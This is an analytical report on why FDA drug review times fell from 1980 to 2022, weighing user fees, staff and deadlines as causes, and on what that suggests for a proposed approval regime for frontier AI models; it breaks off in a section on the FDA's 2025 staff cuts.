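# Why FDA drug reviews became faster between 1980 and 2022, and what that suggests for approving AI systems

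## What is an FDA drug review, and why is its speed cited in debates about AI?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new medicine in the United States. The company sends an application with the results of its laboratory work and its trials on people, and FDA staff examine the evidence and approve or refuse the drug. The median time from first application to approval fell from about 32 months for drugs approved in 1980 to about 11 months for those approved in 2022. In *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating artificial intelligence (AI), Cole Salvador cites this fall as evidence that an approval agency speeds up as it gains experience.

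The FDA's power over new drugs grew out of two disasters, which Salvador describes. In 1937 the firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against strep infections, after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The liquid contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 with a law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to object. After thalidomide, a sedative, caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress amended the law in 1962 to require proof that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to extend the FDA's deadline to 180 days.

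Salvador calls this kind of regime approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests. The United States has no such regime for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a bill proposed on December 4, 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, starts from the premise that no federal law requires anyone to evaluate an AI system's risks before release. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system two months earlier, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, Hinton wants developers to assemble evidence of safety and submit to independent assessment before release, instead of releasing first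 and watching what happens, as they do today.

An obvious objection to requiring FDA-style review of AI systems is the delay. Salvador says that no lead in frontier AI ever lasts longer than a year. If so, a 32-month review would outlast any company's lead, and an 11-month review would still take up most of it. It therefore matters a good deal why the FDA's reviews got shorter and whether an AI regulator could expect the same.

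### From the laboratory to the market

*Drug Approval*, an FDA teaching case, follows an invented diabetes drug, lowagliflozin, from a small company's laboratory to the point of sale. Laboratory and animal work comes first and takes three to six years. Tens of thousands of compounds enter this stage across the industry, and most prove useless or too dangerous.

Before giving the drug to a person, the company must send the FDA its animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, and the plan for its first trial. It then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can put the trial on hold. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small number of people. In Phase 2, researchers look for a suitable dose and the first signs of benefit in patients. Phase 3 trials are large, and the FDA's decision usually depends on their results. The FDA normally wants at least two well-controlled trials that each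 show the drug working, because a single positive result can be due to chance. Human trials take another six to seven years.

FDA officials get involved before the company submits its application. They meet the company at the end of phase 2 to go over the design of the phase 3 trials, including which patients to enroll, what dose to test, and what result will count as success. They meet it again shortly before it applies, to find major unresolved problems. Reviewers then need not argue over anything already settled at these meetings.

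The application itself is a new drug application (NDA) or, for biological products such as antibodies, a biologics license application (BLA). FDA's *What is information is provided to sponsors*

 lists five phases for what follows: a check that the application is complete enough to review, the review proper, an advisory committee meeting, the decision, and follow-up. The completeness check takes up to 60 days, and the FDA can refuse to go further. During the review proper, staff work through the trial data and ask the company for more analyses, while inspectors visit factories and some of the clinics that ran the trials. For some drugs a committee of outside experts gives advice. Toward the end, the company and the agency negotiate the text that will tell doctors how to use the drug.

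The review ends with one of two letters. An approval letter lets the company start selling the drug, while a complete response letter refuses approval and lists the problems. FDA's *Applications for Approval to Market a New Drug* (2008) replaced two older kinds of refusal with the complete response letter. The rule also sets out how a resubmission starts a new review cycle, which is one round of submission, review and decision. The gap between cycles can be short or very long, because the problem may be a small manufacturing fault or the lack of an entire clinical trial. Some companies run out of money and give up.

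### What the clock measures

Because of resubmissions, there are two ways to time a review. Action time runs from the application to the FDA's first formal decision, whatever that decision is. Review time runs from the first application to approval, and includes any time the company spends answering objections. Take an invented drug that the FDA refuses at month 10 and approves at month 22:

| Point in time | What happens | Action time | Review time |
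|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 years before month 0 | Laboratory work and human trials | Not started | Not started |
| Month 0 | The company applies | Starts | Starts |
| Month 10 | The FDA refuses the drug | Stops at 10 months | Still running |
| Months 10 to 16 | The company answers the objections | Over | Still running |
| Month 16 | The company resubmits | Over | Still running |
| Month 22 | The FDA approves the drug | Over | Stops at 22 months |

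The FDA had the application for 16 of the 22 months, and the company had it for the other six. Review time can therefore fall without the FDA working faster, if companies submit better applications and fewer of them need a second cycle. Neither measure includes the decade or so of work before the company applied. Median review times cover only drugs that the FDA eventually approved, so they exclude applications that companies abandoned after a refusal.

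When the FDA approves a drug in the first cycle, the two measures are equal. For example, the maker of benzgalantamine, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, applied on September 27, 2023, and the FDA approved the drug on July 26, 2024, one day short of ten months later (Pharmacy Times, 2025).

The deadlines apply to action time and come from the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 and its renewals (PDUFA), under which companies pay fees and the FDA agrees to target dates for its decisions. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $3.1 million in fiscal year 2022. Under standard review, the target is 12 months from submission for a drug with a new active ingredient and 10 months for other drugs. Priority review shortens these targets to eight and six months. It is available for drugs that could significantly improve safety or effectiveness in treating serious conditions,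 and for a few other categories.

The FDA can meet such a deadline without approving the drug by that date. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, compare the process to academic publishing, where an editor's first answer is often "revise and resubmit." Their data cover 662 approvals. In the first PDUFA period, from 1992 to 1997, the FDA's goal was to act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months, and it generally met its goals. Yet only 14% of the standard drugs in the data had been approved by month 12, and one in ten took longer than 42 months. Terms differ between papers, and Berndt and colleagues call the longer measure "approval time" and the shorter one "review time."

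### The argument from experience

Salvador's figures are review times in the longer sense, and they appear in a discussion of whether approval would slow American AI companies too much. Salvador answers that the process will become "much more efficient" as regulators and firms gain experience with it. The main reason given is that each round of approvals leaves behind evaluations (tests of what a model can do or how it behaves), Advisory Circulars, and safety and security measures, which make the next round easier to plan and carry out. As an example, Salvador cites the fall in median FDA review time from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. The number of new drugs also rose over the same period.

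Advisory Circulars are the Federal Aviation Administration's advice to manufacturers on how to meet its rules. Salvador models the AI scheme mainly on how that agency certifies aircraft. The FDA's closest equivalent is the guidance document, a published statement of what evidence the agency expects and how it will judge that evidence. FDA's *Guidance for Review Staff and Industry* describes such documents as recommendations that reflect the agency's current thinking and have no legal force of their own.

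Besides citing the FDA, Salvador expects an AI regulator to have few applications in its early years, and so more staff time for each, and designs the approval stages to fit how companies already build models. Salvador still ranks delay among the hardest problems for the scheme, because reducing it may weaken scrutiny.

The study that Salvador cites for these figures measures how much review times fell, but it does not test whether experience caused the fall. Its researchers calculated the time from submission to approval for 1,355 new products and compared the medians across periods divided by the passage of two laws. They did not measure reviewers' experience or how much guidance existed at the time of each review. When they discuss causes, they credit PDUFA with giving an underfunded agency with a backlog the resources to review faster.

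Accumulated approvals and guidance could still partly explain why reviews became faster, and the FDA's teaching case suggests how. The consultant in the case expects no advisory committee meeting for lowagliflozin because the FDA has already approved several related drugs. That would save work during the review. The consultant also thinks the company can skip a formal agreement on its trial design, because existing guidance and the labels of recent diabetes drugs already show what trials the FDA will accept. But skipping the agreement would save time years before the application, so it would shorten development and might not shorten the review. Guidance can also add work. Since 2008, the FDA has asked makers of diabetes drugs to show that their products do not unacceptably raise the risk of heart disease, which requires extra data.

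### Other explanations for the fall

The simplest alternative explanation is more money and staff. If an agency hires more reviewers, applications wait less time for one, even if each reviewer works at the same pace. An AI regulator with a large enough budget could get the same benefit in its first year, but could not expect it from time alone.

The effect of deadlines is harder to separate from that of money, because PDUFA brought both together. Deadlines might make managers start work sooner or leave less time to reconsider decisions. They might also have little effect on review time, since the FDA can meet a deadline by sending a refusal. A legal deadline alone is not enough to make reviews fast. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) still gives the FDA 180 days from filing, plus any extension, to approve a new drug or offer the company a hearing. That limit dates from 1962, but the median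 review in 1980 took more than two and a half years.

A change in the mix of drugs could lower the median review time even if the FDA reviewed each kind of drug no faster. Suppose priority reviews always take 8 months and standard reviews always take 18. If the share of approved drugs with priority rises from 30% to 60%, the median falls from 18 months to 8. Something like this could have happened, because the FDA gave priority to many drugs for AIDS and other life-threatening illnesses after pressure from patients' groups. Berndt and colleagues consider it essential to account for such shifts before crediting PDUFA with the fall.

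Some work may also have moved to before the application is submitted at month 0. If officials and the company settle a trial's design at a meeting three years before the application, that work doesn't count toward review time, but it still takes up agency staff and company time. Determining whether patients or companies gained would require looking at the whole period from first trial to approval.

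The remaining possible explanation is a learning effect, meaning that earlier reviews made later ones faster, with staff, deadlines and the kind of product held constant. Reviewers could become more skilled, companies could learn what the FDA expects, or the FDA could produce written guidance that remains available after experienced staff leave. All three would tend to grow over the decades, but the FDA's budget and the share of drugs on faster tracks also grew, so researchers cannot separate these causes using only the overall decline in review times from 1980 to 2022. To find a learning effect, they need to compare reviews that differ in how much experience came before them but are otherwise alike, such as those of the first and fifth drugs of one type under the same deadline.

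## How far did review times fall, and when?

The FDA's median review time fell by about two-thirds between 1980 and 2022. Most of the fall came in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Since about 2000, the median has mostly stayed between 8 and 12 months, with little lasting change. In *Certified Safe*, Salvador writes that review times "steadily declined" over the whole period, which wrongly suggests that every decade of experience brought further gains.

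### The fall, period by period

The study behind Salvador's figures covers the 1,355 drugs with new active ingredients that the FDA approved from 1980 to 2022, including 235 biologics and 17 gene and cell therapies. It excludes vaccines, blood products and allergy extracts, and it reports review times rather than action times.

The median review time was 26.6 months for drugs approved before PDUFA became law in October 1992. It fell to 12.9 months for drugs approved between October 1992 and July 2012, when Congress passed another major drug law, and to 9.9 months for those approved from July 2012 to the end of 2022. The three groups contain 296, 587 and 472 drugs.

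The spread of review times shrank even more than the median. The interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the values, fell from 23.6 months in the first period to 14.9 in the second and 4.1 in the third, which began in 2012. A company applying in the 1980s could easily have waited one year or three.

The researchers also split the record at each renewal of PDUFA. The last column of this table shows what the median would have been at the midpoint of each period if it had fallen at a constant rate from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022.

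| Approval date | Median review time (months) | Interquartile range (months) | Median if the fall had been steady (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 to October 1992 | 26.6 | 23.6 | 28 |
| October 1992 to November 1997 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 22 |
| November 1997 to June 2002 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 20 |
| June 2002 to September 2007 | 10.0 | 18.6 | 17 |
| September 2007 to July 2012 | 10.0 | 10.8 | 15 |
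| July 2012 to August 2017 | 10.6 | 4.1 | 13 |
| August 2017 to December 2022 | 8.1 | 4.2 | 12 |

If the median review time had fallen at a constant rate from 32.5 months to about 11 over 42 years, it would have fallen by about 2.5% a year (32.5 × 0.9745⁴² ≈ 11). At that rate, the median would still have been close to 20 months around 2000, but it was about 12. The median fell by 14.4 months between the first period and the third, then by only 4.1 months over the next two decades. It did not fall between 2002–2007 and 2012–2017.

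The FDA's own data, which Berndt and colleagues used, put the drop at about the same time:

| Period | Median review time (months) | Mean review time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979–86 | 27.1 | 33.6 |
| 1987–92 | 23.8 | 28.2 |
| 1992–97 | 15.2 | 18.6 |
| 1997–2002 | 12.3 | 16.1 |

The means are higher than the medians because a few drugs take many years to review. Before PDUFA, the median had already fallen by three months and the mean by five. The largest drop came next, with the median falling 8.7 months between 1987–92 and 1992–97, out of 14.8 months overall.

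This second source is useful because the study of 1,355 drugs contains some errors. The study gives the median before PDUFA as 26.6 months in one place and 27.1 in another. Its breakdown by type of drug can hardly be right either. It reports an overall median of 24.2 months for a group made up largely of cancer drugs, but the FDA approved more than half of that group after 2012, a period for which the same table shows a median below 10 months. The medians for all drugs together look sound, since they agree well with the FDA's data.

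By the end of the 1990s, reviews were almost as fast as they would be in 2022. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *FDA Median Approval Time Drops To 11.6 Months For FY 1999 Applications* that the median approval time was 12 months for applications from fiscal years 1996 to 1998 and 11.6 months for those from 1999. These figures are no more than about a month above the 2022 figure, although they cover applications for new products generally and so are not strictly comparable with Salvador's.

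### What has happened since 2017

The median review time was 8.1 months for August 2017 to December 2022, but 11 months for 2022 alone, the year Salvador chose as the end point. The median for the rest of that period must therefore have been about 8 months or less, so review times had risen again by 2022.

The median kept rising after 2022. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* puts it at 11.7 months for new drugs approved in 2024. The median was 11.8 months at the FDA's drug center and 10.6 months at its biologics center, which handles gene and cell therapies. The rise is too small to show in a median covering many years. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals, Regulatory Pathways, and Review Time*, by Rodriguez-Monguio, Seoane-Vazquez and Powers, reports a median of 10.0 months for all approvals from July 2012 to 2024.

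Silverman (2026) reported in *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* that median review times in 2025, the most recent full year, matched the PDUFA goals of eight months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard ones.

The rise from 8 to nearly 12 months could reflect a change in the mix of approvals rather than a slowdown in any particular kind of review. In almost every year since 2016, the median has stayed close to 8 months for priority drugs and 12 months for standard drugs, so the overall median can jump from one to the other when the mix changes.

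The FDA has also continued to meet most of its deadlines. It aims to act on time on 90% of submissions in each of ten groups. According to its *Performance Report to Congress*, it did so in all ten groups for submissions received in fiscal year 2024. For new active ingredients and biologics, it acted on time on 38 of 40 priority applications and 27 of the 29 standard applications that had come due or received a decision. By the end of September 2025, it was on target in eight of the ten groups for fiscal year 2025 submissions, but these results are preliminary. Only four of the 30 standard applications for new active ingredients and biologics had received a decision.

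Accounts differ on how often the FDA met its deadlines in 2025. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the drug center approved 44 of the year's 46 new drugs (96%) on time. Analysts at RBC Capital Markets, cited in the trade publication PharmaVoice, found that missed deadlines had risen to 11%, from a usual level of around 4%, in a year of mass layoffs and a government shutdown. They also found that rejections had risen to 15%, from an average of 10%. Both accounts could be right, because the drug center's figure counts only approved drugs, which leaves out applications that were rejected late or were overdue and still undecided.

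### Year of application or year of approval

Researchers can group drugs by the year the company applied or by the year the FDA said yes. The choice sounds like a technicality, but around 1990 it decided whether reviews seemed to be getting faster at all. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, showed this in GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (1995). Its auditors obtained records of every new drug application from 1987 to 1994, including those that the FDA had not approved, and set their own averages beside the ones that the FDA published:

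| Year | Average review time by year of application (months) | Average review time by year of approval (months) | Approvals that had taken more than four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 33.3 | 29.0 | 15% |
| 1988 | 30.1 | 28.9 | 15% |
| 1989 | 25.5 | 30.9 | 20% |
| 1990 | 25.1 | 30.0 | 16% |
| 1991 | 21.1 | 28.5 | 16% |
| 1992 | 19.2 | 32.6 | 23% |
| 1993 | Too early to calculate | 33.1 | 24% |
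| 1994 | Too early to calculate | 25.5 | 10% |

The average review time fell by 42% in five years when grouped by year of application, but rose slightly over the same period when grouped by year of approval. The difference comes from a backlog. A drug submitted in 1987 and approved five years later raises the 1987 average in the first column of figures and the 1992 average in the second. In 1992 and 1993 the FDA cleared many old applications, so the average for approved drugs rose while the agency was catching up. In 1994, once most of the backlog was gone, that average fell by more than seven months.

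Salvador's figures come from a larger study that groups drugs by year of approval, so they probably make the improvement appear a few years later than it happened. Berndt and colleagues selected their drugs by date of application. Their median for 1992–97 is 15.2 months, compared with 18.5 in the larger study, but the two medians for 1997–2002 are almost identical. The backlog is the most likely reason for the earlier gap, although the two studies don't cover exactly the same drugs.

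In GAO's data, the average review time for successful applications with new active ingredients fell from 33 months for those submitted in 1987 to 23 months for those submitted in 1989. The FDA had decided many of the 1989 applications before PDUFA became law, so user fees cannot explain all of the early improvement. Applications from 1991 and 1992 are harder to classify as before or after the fees, because the FDA was still reviewing many of them when the fees began. GAO warned that its data came too early to show the full effect of PDUFA.

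Grouping drugs by year of application also has a weakness, because it misses slow drugs from the last years of the data. GAO's records stopped in May 1995, so a drug submitted in 1992 counted only if it was approved in less than three and a half years, while one submitted in 1987 could take seven. This makes reviews in those last years look faster than they were. GAO judged the effect small because few drugs are approved after very long reviews. Berndt and colleagues had the same problem with applications from around 2002, and added 13 late approvals to reduce it.

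The FDA's latest report to Congress is unclear about which method it uses. The text describes median times for applications received in each year, but the chart below it labels the same years as years of approval.

### Applications that never succeed

The medians leave out drugs the FDA never approved. Of the 700 applications companies submitted from 1987 to 1992, the agency had approved 390 by May 1995. For the other 44%, it had not found the drug safe and effective, or the company had given up.

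Counting only approved drugs could distort the trend. If the FDA began refusing difficult applications that it would once have approved after four years of argument, the median would fall without any drug reaching patients sooner. GAO could check this because it also had data on unsuccessful applications. It took 58 months for half of all applications from 1987 to win approval, and 33 months for half of those from 1992. Among approved drugs alone, the medians for those years were 29.1 and 18.7 months. Leaving out the unsuccessful applications makes the wait look much shorter, but it doesn't explain the fall, which was at least as steep when GAO included them.

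GAO also found that the share of all applications approved within 24 months rose from 23% for those submitted in 1987 to 39% for those submitted in 1992. This is probably the fairest of the comparisons, because it includes applications that were not approved and because GAO's records followed every application for at least 24 months.

Outsiders could not easily repeat this analysis for later decades. When GAO wrote its report, even the existence of an application was a trade secret until the FDA approved it, and GAO described the report as the first to cover all applications. The FDA began publishing its complete response letters, which refuse approval, in September 2025. That year its drug center sent these letters for 18 new drugs and approved 46.

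GAO also estimated that companies accounted for about 20% of the review time for approved applications from 1987 to 1992. Both the FDA's time and the companies' time fell over those years. The exact split depends on when the FDA's time starts again after a refusal. Companies often responded with several batches of data, and GAO counted the time from the first batch onward as the FDA's, which makes the FDA's share look larger.

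The share of deadlines met is a poor substitute for any of these measures. GAO checked FDA decisions on applications from 1987 to 1993 against the deadlines that PDUFA later set. About 67% would have been on time, and that share showed no lasting improvement even though total time to approval fell by more than 40%. FDA officials objected that the comparison was unfair to later years, because meeting a deadline took more work once user fees began. A refusal letter then had to list every deficiency, whereas earlier letters might cover only one part of an application.

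### How much weight a single year can bear

Salvador compares two individual years. Before PDUFA, the FDA approved an average of 23 new drugs a year, and their review times varied widely, so the median for any one year depends partly on chance. An interquartile range of 23.6 months corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17.5 months in a normal distribution, which gives the median a standard error of about 1.25 × 17.5 / √23, or 4.6 months. This is a rough estimate because real review times are skewed, but the median for a typical year in the 1980s could easily have been four or five months higher or lower by chance.

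The 2022 figure has a different weakness. The drug center approved only 37 new drugs that year, the fewest since 2016, compared with between 46 and 59 in each of the other years from 2017 to 2025. Review times vary much less now than in 1980, so chance matters less. But many approvals cluster around 8 and 12 months, so in a year with few approvals, a few more standard drugs can move the median by several months.

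The fall is large under other reasonable choices of start and end point too. Salvador's version, from 32.5 months to 11, is a fall of 66%. Starting instead from the FDA's median of 27.1 months for 1979–86 gives 59%, and ending instead at the 8.1-month median for 2017–2022 gives 75%. Salvador is therefore right about the rough size of the improvement, but the claim that it happened "steadily" is weaker.

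### Was 1980 a fair place to start?

Reliable figures for the years before 1980 are scarce. The FDA file that Berndt and colleagues used goes back to applications from 1965, but FDA officials were confident only that its review times from 1975 onward were complete. GAO looked only at applications from 1987 onward because 1987 was the first full year after a major change in the FDA's procedures, and it thought older applications would not show how the agency then worked.

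The median of 32.5 months was more than five times the 180-day limit set in 1962. Reviews in the 1940s and 1950s were probably far shorter than 32.5 months, because the limit was then 60 days and a company could start selling its drug if the FDA did not object in time. If so, review times rose a long way before they fell, and Salvador's series starts near the peak.

By 1980, the FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 42 years, as long as the period from 1980 to 2022, and the median wait was more than two and a half years. The two periods are not fully comparable, because Congress made reviews harder in 1962 by requiring proof that drugs work. But the FDA had been judging effectiveness for 18 years when the decline that Salvador describes began.

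## How much of the fall came from user fees, staff and deadlines?

Review times fell fastest in the years after Congress passed PDUFA in 1992. The law accounts for about 62% of the fall between 1991 and 2002, according to the most detailed estimate. The effects of the money, extra staff and deadlines are much harder to separate because all three arrived together, and researchers who have tried disagree.

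### The bargain of 1992

The drug industry had opposed user fees, but according to Olson (2002), it supported them in 1992 mainly because the FDA offered faster reviews in return. While the bill was still in committee, FDA commissioner David Kessler wrote to the committee chairmen with targets for the agency to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard applications within 12. The agency also promised to clear its backlog within 24 months of the program's start (Olson 2009, *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches*).

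In fiscal year 1993, a company paid $100,000 for each application with clinical data, plus smaller annual fees for its factories and the products it already sold. The FDA had to use the money to speed up reviews of new drugs, and spent most of it hiring reviewers. It could not use the fees for generic drugs, medical devices, food, or monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

Congress could not cut the FDA's ordinary budget as the fees came in, because the fees were meant to add to that budget, not replace it. A version of this rule still applies. *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for U.S. Biopharmaceutical Innovation*, a briefing from the think tank ITIF, explains that the FDA must return the fees if congressional funding drops below a threshold based on its 1997 level.

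Congress had to renew the program every five years. Each year the FDA had to report to Congress on how many deadlines it had met, and Congress could let the fees lapse if the results were poor. The 180-day limit of 1962 had carried no such penalty, and the FDA seldom met it.

Congress has renewed the program every five years, most recently in 2022. The 1997 renewal shortened the target for standard reviews from 12 months to 10. The FDA now starts the clock for drugs with new active ingredients only after checking that the application is complete. The current law expires on September 30, 2027. *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, a summary by the law firm Akin, describes the goals the FDA has proposed for the following five years.

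Net fee income rose from $28.5 million in fiscal year 1993 to $149.1 million in 2002, according to Berndt and colleagues, and the FDA collected $1.46 billion in 2025. These figures are not adjusted for inflation. Fees covered 47% of the cost of reviewing drug applications in 2002. ITIF puts their share at roughly 70% today.

Staff numbers rose more slowly. The FDA's drug center had the equivalent of 1,408 full-time employees in 1992 and 1,780 in 2000. *Fixing the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, an opinion article in Drug Discovery News that criticizes the agency, counts only people who review drugs and says their number doubled from 1,300 in 1992 to 2,600 in 2007. Under the 2022 renewal, the FDA agreed to hire another 352 people by 2027.

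### What would have happened without PDUFA?

Review times were already falling before 1992, so a simple comparison of before and after would give PDUFA too much credit. Berndt and colleagues tried to estimate how far they would have fallen anyway. They used 662 approved drugs, of which companies had submitted 321 before PDUFA and 341 after it, and fitted this equation:

ln(review time) = constant − 0.017 × (years since 1979) − 0.081 × (PDUFA years, first act) − 0.037 × (PDUFA years, second act) + other factors

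"PDUFA years" counts the years since the law took effect, from 1 for applications in fiscal year 1993 to 10 for those in 2002. The first act covers applications up to September 1997, and the second those from then until September 2002. Because the equation uses the logarithm of review time, each coefficient is close to a percentage change per year. Review times were falling by about 1.7% a year before PDUFA. The researchers estimated an extra decline of about 7.6% a year under the first act and 3.6% under the second.

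For an application from fiscal year 1995, the third PDUFA year, the PDUFA term is −0.081 × 3 = −0.243, which makes the expected review about a fifth shorter than under the older trend alone.

The other factors include the type of disease, whether it was rare, whether the drug had priority status, and whether the company was American. Other things being equal, priority drugs took 61% as long as standard ones.

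To estimate what would have happened without the law, the researchers set both PDUFA terms to zero and kept the 1.7% trend. These are the resulting averages for a drug with typical characteristics:

| | 1991 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated review time without PDUFA (months) | 24.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| Estimated review time with PDUFA (months) | 24.2 | 14.9 | 14.2 |
| Share of the fall since 1991 credited to PDUFA | | 80% | 62% |

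Without PDUFA, the average would have fallen by 3.8 months in ten years (24.2 × 0.983¹⁰ ≈ 20.4). With it, the average fell by about 10 months, so by this estimate the law accounts for the other 6.2. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives the fall without PDUFA as 6%. A fall from 24.2 to 20.4 months is 16%, which is the figure in the body of the paper.

The remaining 38% belongs to the older trend, which may include gains from experience along with much else.

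### How firm is the 62%?

The estimate depends heavily on the 1.7% trend, which is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 3.3% a year. At 0.1%, PDUFA would account for almost all of the fall. At 3.3%, the average would have reached about 17 months by 2002 without the law, and PDUFA's share would be just under a third. This calculation is rough because it holds the 14.2-month figure fixed.

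The trend may also have changed before PDUFA. The drop GAO found between applications from 1987 and 1989 was far steeper than 1.7% a year. If reviews were already speeding up in the late 1980s, assuming a constant trend from 1979 overstates PDUFA's effect.

There is also an error in the other direction, because Berndt and colleagues grouped drugs by date of application. A drug submitted in 1991 counts as pre-PDUFA even if the FDA finished reviewing it with staff paid for by the fees. This would make the pre-PDUFA trend look steeper than it was, and PDUFA's effect look smaller.

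The researchers also tested whether reviews took longer when the FDA had no confirmed commissioner, measuring vacancies in four ways. In three versions, the trend before PDUFA vanished and the estimated effect of PDUFA grew, which raises doubts about the trend. The researchers put little trust in these results. One version implied that any vacancy during a review made it 48% longer, which they considered implausible. Long reviews are also more likely to overlap with a vacancy simply because they are long.

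How much each act contributed is less certain than their combined effect. The equation makes PDUFA's effect proportional to the number of years since 1992, but uses a different rate for each act. When the rate changes, the predicted average jumps from about 15 months in 1997 to 17.6 months in 1998, then falls to 14.2 by 2002. Most of that jump probably comes from the form of the equation rather than from a change at the FDA. The FDA's own medians do support the conclusion that the largest gains came early. Berndt and colleagues suggest that the agency made the easiest improvements first.

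Even a precise estimate from this method would not show why PDUFA worked. The equation has no term for staff or budgets, so the 62% combines the effects of the money, the deadlines, and any other change after 1992 that departed from the old trend.

### The case for staff

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000, and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. They also concluded that the amount of money for staff mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. On this view, Congress could have achieved most of the benefit of PDUFA by giving the FDA a larger budget.

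Their method estimates how likely the FDA is, at each point in time, to approve an application it has not yet approved. It can therefore use all 843 applications, while an ordinary median would cover only the 523 that the FDA had approved.

Carpenter's *Commands and Estimates* reports several versions of the model, five of which control for the company, the disease and the year of submission. These five differ mainly in the statistical distribution they assume for review times. The effect of 100 extra staff ranges from 2.4 to 6.0 months. In all five, the year of submission makes no clear difference once staff numbers are included. Berndt and colleagues' 1.7% trend might therefore partly reflect growth in staff.

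The drug center gained 372 staff between 1992 and 2000. At an estimated 3.3 months per 100 staff, that would cut review times by 12.3 months. The mean review time in the FDA's data fell by 12.1 months between 1987–92 and 1997–2002, so added staff alone could apparently explain the whole improvement. The close match is partly luck, though, because the low estimate gives a cut of 9 months and the high estimate gives 22.

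Each additional reviewer must save less time as reviews get shorter, so the effect cannot stay at 3.3 months per 100 reviewers as the agency grows. If the number of reviewers rose by 1,300 between 1992 and 2007, that rate would give a cut of 43 months, which is longer than the average review in 1980.

A more serious problem is that staff numbers and deadlines changed together. Controlling for the year of submission removes the effect of anything that changed gradually, but PDUFA's deadlines arrived all at once, so some of the estimated effect of staff could be due to the deadlines. Carpenter acknowledges that the study is observational and cannot separate the effect of staff from that of other changes made at the same time. However, the data start 15 years before the fees, so the estimate also draws on earlier staffing changes, when reviews were already getting somewhat faster.

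### The case for deadlines

The economist Mary Olson replied to Carpenter and colleagues in January 2004 with *PDUFA Matters*, as the title appears in her curriculum vitae (Olson 2024). She had already argued in 2002 that extra resources alone could not explain the change, and that PDUFA worked largely by changing the FDA's incentives.

Olson's simplest evidence is that from 1971 to 1992, before the FDA charged user fees, reviews tended to take longer when the drug center had more staff. Congress also raised the FDA's budget several times in that period, with little effect on speed. More staff was associated with faster reviews only after 1992.

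Olson then estimated average review times for each year from 1971 to 1998. Reviews were 34% to 35% shorter after the 1992 law, even with the FDA's budget or staff and the number of applications held constant.

The pattern of gains across drugs also fits this account. Olson compared drugs approved in 1990–92 with those approved in 1993–95. Before the fees, heart drugs, painkillers and drugs for the nervous system took significantly longer to review than others. Afterward these differences faded, and priority status had a larger effect on review times. This is what one would expect if FDA staff were working to PDUFA's targets, which vary by priority status but not by type of disease. Olson notes that extra staff could also have helped with the more complicated applications.

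There are good replies to each of these points. Congress may have given the FDA more staff because the agency's backlog was growing, in which case slow reviews led to the hiring. Olson's averages group drugs by year of approval, which could hide some of the benefit of extra staff while the FDA was clearing its backlog. The regression uses only 28 yearly averages, six of them from after 1992, and its estimate of 34% to 35% includes the effects of anything else that changed at the FDA in those six years.

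| Study | Data | Main finding | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues | 662 approved drugs | PDUFA accounts for 62% of the fall from 1991 to 2002 | Money, staff and deadlines |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 843 applications, approved or not | 3.3 months less per 100 extra staff | Staff and other changes made in 1992 |
| Olson | Yearly averages, 1971–1998 | Reviews 34–35% shorter after 1992, with staff or budget held constant | Deadlines and other changes after 1992 |

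These findings are hard to reconcile. Berndt and colleagues estimate that PDUFA had cut review times about 33% by 1997, including any effect of hiring. Olson finds almost the same reduction excluding the effect of hiring. If both are right, the extra staff contributed almost nothing, but Carpenter and colleagues' estimate implies that the extra staff could account for the entire fall.

*Hire Don't Fire at the FDA*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, cites all three studies as evidence that PDUFA worked mainly by paying for more staff. That is a misreading, because Berndt and colleagues did not measure staff and Olson argued that resources were not enough.

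The most plausible explanation is that the effects of staff and deadlines depended on each other. The FDA had a deadline from 1962 and missed it for decades, and Olson's figures suggest that it gained staff before 1992 without getting faster. In 1992 it got more staff and a deadline it had reason to meet. If so, it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the fall, because removing either one might have lost most of the gain.

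The deadlines seem to matter more now than in the 1990s. Fee income grew almost tenfold between 2002 and 2025, yet the median review time changed little. The medians for priority and standard drugs are now close to their targets. The FDA gets no credit under the targets for finishing early, so it may spend extra money on harder applications or other work instead of shorter reviews. A literature review covered by RAPS (2026), a society for regulatory professionals, found that PDUFA and extra staff made reviews faster, and that decisions bunched around the deadlines.

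### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 the FDA lost a large part of its staff while the deadlines stayed the same. On April 1, about 3,500 employees received layoff notices. The government cut many of the project managers, regulatory lawyers and policy experts who support reviewers and inspectors, though it did not target the reviewers and inspectors themselves, Pink Sheet reported. Other employees retired or left.

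At the end of September 2025, the FDA's drug center had 1,093 fewer employees than a year earlier, and its biologics center had 224 fewer (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Both centers had grown the year before. The FDA said it lost one-fifth of its review staff in 2025 (Gingery, 2026, *US FDA Says One-Fifth Of Review Staff Lost In 2025*).

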